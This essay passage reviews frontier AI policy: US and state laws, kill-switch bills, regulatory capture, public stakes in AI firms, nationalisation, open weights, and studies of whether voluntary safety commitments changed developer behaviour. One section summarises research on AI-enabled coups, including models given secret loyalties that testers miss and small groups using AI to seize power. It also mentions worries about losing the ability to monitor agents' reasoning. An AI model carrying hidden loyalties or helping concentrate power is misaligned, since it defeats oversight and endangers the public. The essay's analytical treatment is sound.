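Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Tam's *United States*, a November overview from the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports, evaluations before release, or a means of shutting down dangerous systems. One is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) says it could become the first comprehensive American framework.

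The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, focuses on models that are already running. In July, Soares described the idea as giving developers the option to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks. The effect of such a law depends on what triggers a shutdown, who may order one, and what a company pays for each day it delays. If a single official may order a shutdown over any "severe risk", the law would leave almost as much to discretion as the export order did. Requiring a judge to confirm the order within a week would limit that discretion without slowing the first response.

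A daily penalty also has to be larger than the daily income from the model. If Larch brings in $5 million a day, a daily penalty of $1 million leaves its maker $4 million better off for each day it refuses to shut the model down. A shutdown requirement, like an export order, can't reach copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

States have moved faster, though with milder laws. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which relies on disclosure. New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped the ban in negotiations with the governor.

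| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
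| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The model with 300 billion weights described above would fall under the strictest European rules but not under California's. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers. These laws could still help a future federal regulator, because incident reports would show which dangers are common enough to test for. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

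Companies dislike having to follow several such laws at once. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law should replace state rules because differing rules are costly and confusing. Amodei's minimum standard would still let state rules differ. But an unenforced federal law that overrode state laws would leave the public with less protection than it has now. A reasonable compromise would override state law only on matters the federal regulator actually tests.

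The United Kingdom has no law of this kind. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it now puts agreement on international principles ahead of a bill. A British law alone could do little more than keep a model out of Britain, since foreign companies train nearly all frontier models. But negotiations between states can take years, and until they succeed Britain depends on companies' goodwill.

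### Whether large firms would capture the regulator

David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which established firms gain control of the agency meant to supervise them. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers, and said Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes him calling the plan "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting that the delays would let China win.

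Others fear for smaller companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out everyone else (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, said American developers were losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and wanted barriers they could define themselves (Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*).

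This objection has some historical support. The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major carriers from 1938 until deregulation in 1978. But the board could reject an airline because it thought the market had enough, a reason that a safety regulator doesn't have. If the law requires the regulator to clear any model that passes a published test, the regulator can't protect Larch's maker by rejecting a safer newcomer.

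Newcomers would still pay more relative to their revenue. A $20 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for a company with $40 million. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The hardest case is a small company that suddenly builds an excellent model. Exempting it would be dangerous, but the government could pay for its tests.

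The law could also limit queues by setting a deadline. When large American companies plan a merger, they must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or persuade a court to stop them. Under the same rule for models, a backlog at the agency would not by itself hold up a release past the deadline. An overworked agency could let a risky model through, so it would need enough staff to finish its reviews in time.

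The evidence about Amodei's motives is mixed. He insists that developers remain liable after complying with the law and invites states to go further, which a company that wanted the law to protect it would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden many state laws, and the company had gone public only 11 days before the November essay. The safest course is to assume that every developer will lobby for its own advantage, and to require each one to publish what it asks for.

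Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, which is that the power would favour companies that keep their weights private, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator has to be sure before publication. It also has to test the model without safeguards, because users can remove them. An open-weight model may therefore fail where an equally capable hosted model would pass, although this reflects a real difference in risk. A fair rule would compare the model with what people can already download, much as Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models after the bypass.

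### Abuse of the power and lack of skill

Le Pogam also complained that Amodei worries a lot about whether AI will behave and very little about the officials who would hold a kill switch. China shows how a government can use such a power. Since 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and assess their security, under rules that also require content to reflect "core socialist values". An American administration might likewise call a model unsafe because it disliked the model's answers or its developer's politics.

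Supporters reply that the executive already has such a power through export controls, and a statute could confine it. It would do so only if Congress also stopped officials from using the older powers instead. The findings required by the supply-chain law did little to protect Anthropic after two judges read one verb broadly. A better law would define the dangerous capabilities precisely, ban decisions based on a model's opinions, and require judges to examine the evidence themselves. An independent commission would help less than it once did, because President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC in 2025 despite a law meant to protect them.

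Political pressure can also make a regulator too timid. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

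The last objection is that officials won't understand what they regulate. In aviation, one of Amodei's models for mandatory rules, the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that couldn't match the laboratories' salaries might depend on laboratory employees in the same way. Licensed testers and embedded evaluators would bring in more expertise, as long as the agency, rather than the developer, chose them and controlled their pay.

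Skilled staff would still need reliable tests. Desai pointed out that Amodei wants to block models above certain capability thresholds but concedes that the measures for doing so are still in development. Legislators could start with the abilities that testers measure best, such as hacking, and let the agency add others after public comment. For abilities not yet covered, a law could require assessments and incident reports now and delay the power to block until the tests are good enough to hold up on appeal.

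## The case for public ownership and the case for spreading control

Even if a government could block models, a developer's shareholders would keep its profits and control most of its decisions. Supporters of public ownership want to change that. They want the public to get a share of the gains from AI, which may enrich a few companies while it takes other people's jobs. They also want the public to have some control over the choices that a few executives now make, since those choices affect everyone. These aims are separate, because a government can get a share of the profits without gaining control, or the reverse.

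Opponents of public ownership agree that a few executives have too much power. But they think a state that also owned the laboratories would have even more, and they would rather spread control among many groups.

### Shares for income

In June 2026 President Trump said that "pieces" of the AI companies could go to the American public, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reports that he was considering dividend payments and expected people to like AI better if they benefited from it. When TIME asked him in the autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

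OpenAI had already discussed a more definite proposal, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The company would give 5% of its shares to a public fund, and it wanted other American developers to do the same. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute $2.1 billion annually, or about $6 for each American.

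The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the nearest precedent. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion (433.3 million shares at $20.47 each). The money came from federal awards that Intel was already due to receive. The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

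One term of the deal does put pressure on management. If Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's shares have since risen to several times that price, so selling the factories would cost its other shareholders billions.

The investment has done very well so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts its value at about $41 billion, down from as much as $61 billion only weeks earlier. In its rescue of General Motors after 2008, the government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker for about 60% of the shares and lost roughly $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025). A fund with such holdings could pay for occasional bonuses more safely than for anything people rely on every month.

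Anthropic prefers taxes and has explored a "digital dividend", which Rai, in *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake*, describes as payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which is a much larger claim on a profitable developer than 5% of its shares. But a developer that spends everything on growth has no profits to tax, while its share price may already reflect profits that investors expect ten years from now. Shares therefore let the public benefit earlier, as long as the developer eventually makes those profits.

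### What votes and vetoes would add

| Arrangement | Income for the public | Control for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI companies | A share of profits, sales or energy use | None |
| Passive shares, as at Intel | Dividends and any rise in price | Almost none |
| 5% with ordinary votes | The same | 5% of the votes at shareholder meetings |
| One board seat | None | Inside information and one vote among the directors |
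| Special share, as at US Steel | None | Veto over listed decisions, and one director |
| 50% with votes, as Sanders proposes | Half of the gains | Half of the votes and board seats |

The special share, often called a "golden share", is nearly the reverse of the Intel deal. The government got one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The law firm Cravath says the share brings no economic benefit but gives the government extraordinary rights over how the company is run. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send jobs abroad or close factories (Fortune, 2025). The government can also appoint one independent director, according to the law firm Weil.

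A golden share in Larch's maker could require the company to get the government's consent before publishing the weights, moving training abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. The company would keep control over everything else. This is more precise than holding half the votes, and it costs taxpayers nothing. Its weakness is that it sets no standard for giving or refusing consent. Trump (2025) wrote in a November letter that he, as president, holds the golden share in US Steel himself. A similar share covering model releases would give one person the kind of discretion that critics objected to in the export order on Fable.

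Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income from AI companies and control over them. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the fund. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

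The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But OpenAI and Anthropic could supply only about $0.9 trillion of the fund, which is half their combined value in mid-2026. Most of the rest would have to come from larger companies, and the bill would require those with other businesses to split off their AI work so that the public could own half of it.

Paying the dividend could also weaken the fund's control. Young AI developers rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its share of the votes would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. American Action Forum reads the bill as fixing the stake permanently at 50%, which would protect the votes but leave the source of the early payments unclear.

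A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund's directors would have to pursue goals such as public safety even at the shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not make Larch's maker spend more on safety unless at least one other shareholder or director agreed.

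Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that his plan and the 5% idea were "two very different things". He is right, because only his plan would give the public much say. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

### A regulator that owns shares

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to limit its releases. A larger stake would give the government more power to stop a release, but also more financial reason not to. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 3%, or about $26 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose $1.3 billion, while one with a 50% stake would lose $13 billion.

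Government shareholding also makes favouritism more likely. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*) that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has a personal stake in the teams. OpenAI's suggestion of equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce the temptation to favour one of them, but the government would still be tempted to go easy on all of them or to keep out newcomers in which it has no stake.

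The government also earns some of its chip income from its regulatory decisions. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences. The government therefore loses potential revenue whenever it refuses a licence on security grounds.

The R Street Institute argues that even a small stake becomes a means of control when politicians can influence the company in other ways. Intel is a possible example, but Trump called for its chief executive to resign days before the government owned any shares, so that pressure came from his office and didn't depend on ownership. Passive terms limit what the government can do as a shareholder, but not as a regulator or customer.

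Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, would pursue public income and influence over AI separately. They cite Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and where the government's dependence on those companies has held back climate policy. They would raise income with a tax, such as one on data centres' energy use. To gain influence, they want a public institution to build its own models, which private companies would have to match or beat to win customers.

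Their division of labour fits the evidence better than the 50% plan does. A tax also gives the government a reason to want the industry to grow, without tying public money to the share price of particular companies. The hard part is building a public model good enough to put pressure on the leading developers. Their example, the Swiss model Apertus, is strong on openness and legal compliance, but they concede it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

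### When the government leads development

A state that wants full control could take over AI development. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks outright nationalisation is unlikely because the government would have to pay market prices or fight the owners in court. Buying only OpenAI and Anthropic at their mid-2026 valuations would cost $1.8 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the US federal government spends in a year.

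Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors in several allied countries. The partners would proceed in five stages:

1. The allies agree on funding and companies for a pilot, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
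2. They build a computing cluster and train one frontier model there.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they pay for larger clusters one generation at a time.
4. They bring in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by buying up the best chips.
5. They offer rival states monitoring and verification, as in arms control.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. He puts the national project first only for security, because the state can vet staff and guard the weights, and last for resistance to misuse. These rankings are his judgements, and he says the field has no consensus.

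The weakest part of the allied design is how it divides decision-making power. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, while allies can advise, complain or leave. But the cluster would be in the United States, so an ally that left might lose both its access and the money it had put in. The export order on Fable made no exception for allies, so they have reason to ask for firmer rights before they pay.

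In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalization" for a slower process, in which companies stay privately owned but the government takes over decisions one at a time through security rules, contracts and oversight. The United States had done some of this by December 2026. Officials had tested unreleased models, chosen some of OpenAI's early customers and reportedly asted two companies to pause research. This process gives the state control but no income, and it doesn't require the single vote in Congress that a purchase would probably need.

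National laboratories offer a middle course. The US Energy Department owns 17 of them, and contractors run all but one. The government sets the mission, while the contractor hires the scientists and can pay them more than civil servants earn. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them, and running their data centres like water or power utilities. The government could buy the companies cheaply after a collapse, but Anthropic has since gone public and OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

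They would also bring pay into line with the civil service. Many of the best researchers would then leave for any private laboratory still hiring. Contractor-run laboratories would avoid much of that loss. Belfield notes that strict security might still drive people away, because it can mean windowless rooms, limits on travel and a ban on foreign staff.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Supporters of a state project often cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It moved the wartime bomb programme from the army to a five-member civilian commission and made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Information about weapons and their production became secret automatically, even if a private scientist discovered it. A joint committee of Congress supervised the commission, and companies such as General Electric ran plants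 under contract. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954 and their fuel from 1964.

The precedent shows that a democracy can put a dangerous technology under civilian public ownership and later loosen its control. But in 1946 the government had no one to buy out, since it had paid for the whole programme. The programme also had almost no customers, whereas AI developers serve hundreds of millions of people. Rivals abroad already have capable models, and researchers have published much of the science, so automatic secrecy would come too late.

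The materials differ as well. A bomb needs kilograms of metal that only large plants can produce, and that metal can't be reused. A thief can copy Larch's weights without removing the original, and every copy works. Chips are more like uranium than weights are. Belfield observes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, with only one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. However, limits on chips work less well if better methods let developers train the same model with less computing.

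The Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had sent scientists to the wartime project. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Allies shut out of an American AI project would have the same reason to start one of their own.

### How China's state holds influence

China's government gets considerable control from very small shareholdings. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats. In 2023 a fund set up by the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. ByteDance and Alibaba both develop advanced models. A 1% stake earns little money, so the government must want these stakes mainly for the board seats and access.

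China's government also influences developers through law. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work. Public chatbots must comply with the registration and content rules described earlier. Cities also invest directly. In 2025, for example, the developer Zhipu raised money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

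The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that shareholdings are a poor guide to the state's power over Chinese firms, because private companies depend on officials' goodwill almost as much as state-owned ones do. The point applies outside China too. An American fund could hold half of a developer's shares and still have less influence over it than an official who decides whether the developer may export its next model.

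### The danger of joining state and laboratory

People who seize power by force have always needed many helpers. The coup attempt by hard-line Soviet leaders in August 1991 failed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A ruler who uses AI systems to operate drones and do clerical work needs fewer people, which leaves fewer who can refuse orders.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take power. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems trained to obey him. A developer or an official could give a model a secret loyalty that testers miss and that remains after the army adopts the model. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone trying to stop them. In a passage quoted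 in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), they warn that one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping him.

Joining a laboratory to the state makes all three easier. The state already has the army, the police and the power to keep secrets, and it would gain the model and the people who train it. In a secret project, fewer outsiders could search the model for hidden loyalties. An employee who saw something wrong might also break the law by reporting it.

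*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country's or company's lead could grow quickly if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another on the same path. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 19% ahead. But if the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three, the leader is twice as capable by the time the other project is a year and a half in.

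These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on the leader staying ahead. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the leader while others catch up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentration alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone predicting one must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Courts, elections and a divided army would still be obstacles.

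Supporters of public ownership can also answer that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about company executives as well as officials, and that an executive with exclusive access to frontier AI is not accountable to voters. A legislature that owned half the company could at least demand to see what the executive was doing. Exclusive access is therefore dangerous whoever has it, and some forms of public ownership would reduce it. Sanders's bill might reduce it inside each company, but it would also give seven people a blocking vote in all the leading companies. Much would depend on their independence, and the president's removal of the FTC's Democratic members shows that a law alone may not protect it.

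### Several centres that can each refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems, so that no single group has exclusive access. Having several developers also means that one can refuse an improper order. But when Anthropic refused the Department of Defense's terms, other companies accepted them.

A refusal is much more likely to stop an action that needs everyone's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. Suppose three developers each have an independent 70% chance of refusing an unlawful order. If the government needs only one of them, the order is blocked only if all three refuse, which has a 34% chance of happening. If it needs all three, one refusal is enough, and the chance of at least one is 97%.

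Requiring everyone's consent can block lawful work. If each developer wrongly refuses one lawful request in ten, the group blocks 27% of lawful requests. An army couldn't operate like that from day to day. The rule makes more sense for rare decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changing the loyalties or legal limits trained into a military model. The people who consent could come from Congress, the courts and an inspector general's office as well as from companies. This would also address the complaint that no voter chose the developers.

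The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, and they may not. One official could threaten all of them, or their models could share a flaw. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of companies' paid use of language models through direct software connections in 2025, and warns that failures in these services could spread to many businesses at once.

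Competition between centres also creates pressure to hurry. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow itself but not the others, and that one which pauses alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Belfield would put the riskiest training in one project partly for this reason. Pooling control may protect better against a careless race, though spreading it protects against a misuse of power. Belfield's allied project is meant to provide some of both protections, and would work better if allies had votes on dangerous uses as well as the right to leave.

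### Open weights as a remedy

Publishing a model's weights spreads control further than any agreement between companies can. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, every customer lost access at once, but a university running an open-weight model on its own machines would have been unaffected. Its researchers could also look for hidden loyalties in the model without asking the developer's permission, and its country would depend less on decisions in Washington or Beijing.

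Open weights only partly equalise power, because running a model also takes chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A university can afford that. But a government with a million such chips could run about 77,000 copies of the model, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that kind of scale. Anyone who wants to disperse power therefore also has to consider who owns the data centres.

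When a model's weights are published, criminals get them too and can remove the safeguards. Defenders have to protect every hospital, because an attacker needs to find only one that is unpatched. The imbalance could be worse for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Supporters of open weights can reply that defenders can use the models too, and that a ban in one country would leave its people relying on models published in another. This reply is fairly strong for ordinary hacking tools but weak for a model that would give a small group a new means of mass killing.

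Governments could fund open models where the risks are low. Switzerland's public universities built the Apertus model on public supercomputers, and anyone can download it, so it combines public ownership with dispersed control. A government could pay for stronger models of this kind and test each one before publishing it.

The obvious compromise for the most capable models is to publish their weights after a delay. Larch's maker might publish the weights a year after release, once software suppliers had fixed the flaws Larch can find. Schneier and Sanders put open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading laboratories, so a year would be a long wait. It would also give whoever controls the newest models a year's head start on everyone else, which is what people who fear concentrated power most want to prevent.

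## Whether these measures change what developers do

A developer may do what a government wants because of the government or for other reasons. Suppose an AI company promises the White House in June that outsiders will test its models, and the tests take place in September. The company may have arranged the tests because of its promise, but it may also have planned them before anyone asked, or its largest customers may have insisted on them.

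To separate these explanations, researchers need data from before and after a measure takes effect, both for companies it covers and for companies it doesn't. Suppose a new rule covers four developers but not four others. The covered developers let outsiders test 50% of their new models before the rule and 80% after it, while the other four go from 40% to 60% over the same period. The developers without the rule improved by 20 points, so the rule probably accounts for only about 10 of the 30 points gained by those it covers.

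Comparing developers subject to a measure with other developers assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. This is hard to defend with so few frontier developers, because one chief executive's change of mind can shift a group's average. A measure can also affect companies it doesn't name. After the export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its own next model, so OpenAI can't serve as an unaffected comparison. No published study of AI developers meets the full standard for showing that a measure changed their behavior.

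### The 2023 promises to the White House

Researchers know most about the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained, which included testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and reporting publicly on what they can do. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

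Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it lists fit the lower figure.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would also have scored zero. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because those that make neither got full marks.

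These scores show how much of the promised work companies had done, but not whether they did it because of the promise. All 16 companies had signed, leaving no non-signers to compare them with, and nobody had scored them on the same indicators before 2023. Some of the promised work was already under way. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts adversarially test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the first signatures. Every company met the indicator for reporting a model's capabilities, but companies also have a commercial reason to publicize those.

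The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If the most willing companies sign first, a simple comparison of signatories with other companies will overstate the promise's effect, because it will include differences that existed before the promise.

The change of president offered a better test, because companies that had acted mainly to please Biden's White House should have done less once Trump took office. In November 2024, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies would say they were sticking to the commitments, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The researchers stopped collecting documents three weeks before Trump took office, but someone could still score the same 30 indicators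 again and look for a drop.

The commitments probably had some effect on disclosure. FedScoop noted that Google and Salesforce had published updates on how they were meeting them, which the companies are very unlikely to have done if they had made no commitments.

### Safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for recognising and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

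A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores don't come only from gaps in the science. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. The researchers graded companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a careful developer with a vague policy would score badly.

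The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers practice and grades companies about every six months. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. Since the previous winter, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit.

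Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Another panel might have given higher grades. But the evidence that companies have retreated doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the companies' pledges.

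The law seems to have had some effect on what companies write. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The three Chinese developers in its index, which answer mainly to Chinese rules, had published none, but they are only a rough comparison group because they differ from the American companies in many other ways. Mistral, the French developer, came last overall despite working under European law. It may still have complied, because the EU's code of practice has companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, whereas California's SB 53 makes large developers publish theirs.

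SB 53 may also discourage firm promises, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework and vague promises are harder to break. But promises were already weakening before any such law existed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a promise Anthropic made in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having defined the fourth in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024, almost a year before California passed SB 53.

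Competition explains the retreat better. Some companies told the Future of Life Institute's reviewers or the public that any pause would depend on what competitors did. So the evidence fits a law that got developers to write longer policies but couldn't stop them from weakening their most demanding promise.

### The Joint Commitment and the dismissals at OpenAI

Nobody can yet audit the Joint Commitment of September 29, 2026, because its first deadline is December 31. Its effect will be hard to measure even after that. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could use different auditors and tests and both truthfully say they had complied. Microsoft, which didn't sign, could serve as a comparison. Someone would need to record now which companies already use outside evaluators, or the accord will get credit for arrangements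 that came before it.

After the Hugging Face hack in July, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that METR's team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the same week that it signed the accord. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its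 agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI, however, said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is critical of the company, reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI did not disclose what the information was.

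Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a genuine confidentiality rule and enforce it more strictly against people it finds troublesome. To find out, an investigator would have to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule, and only OpenAI has those records.

The dismissals matter for the accord whichever account is right. An auditor with six days in the building depends on employees to explain where to look. If employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly, the audit may miss the worst problems even if the company hires its auditor on time. In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. According to thezvi, OpenAI says it strongly supports open discussion and safety auditing. Whether METR or an evaluator like it gets similar access to OpenAI's next model will be a better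 sign than either statement.

### Whether the "unbiased AI" order changed models' answers

The effect of the July 2025 order on "unbiased AI" should be easier to measure, because anyone can ask a model the same political questions before and after it.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* comes closest to a proper before-and-after comparison. Its researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, using the exact wording of researcher David Rozado's 2024 test. They asked each question three times in separate chats and usually took the most common answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama still leaned left when they answered, while Gemini consistently refused. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, moved noticeably to the right, and it still scored on the left in the second quiz. Musk had publicly promised in July 2025 to fix a Grok answer he disliked, so his politics explain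 the shift at least as well as the order does.

The tests probably came too early to show much of an effect. One of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only about two months after the order. The detailed rules did not appear until that December, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

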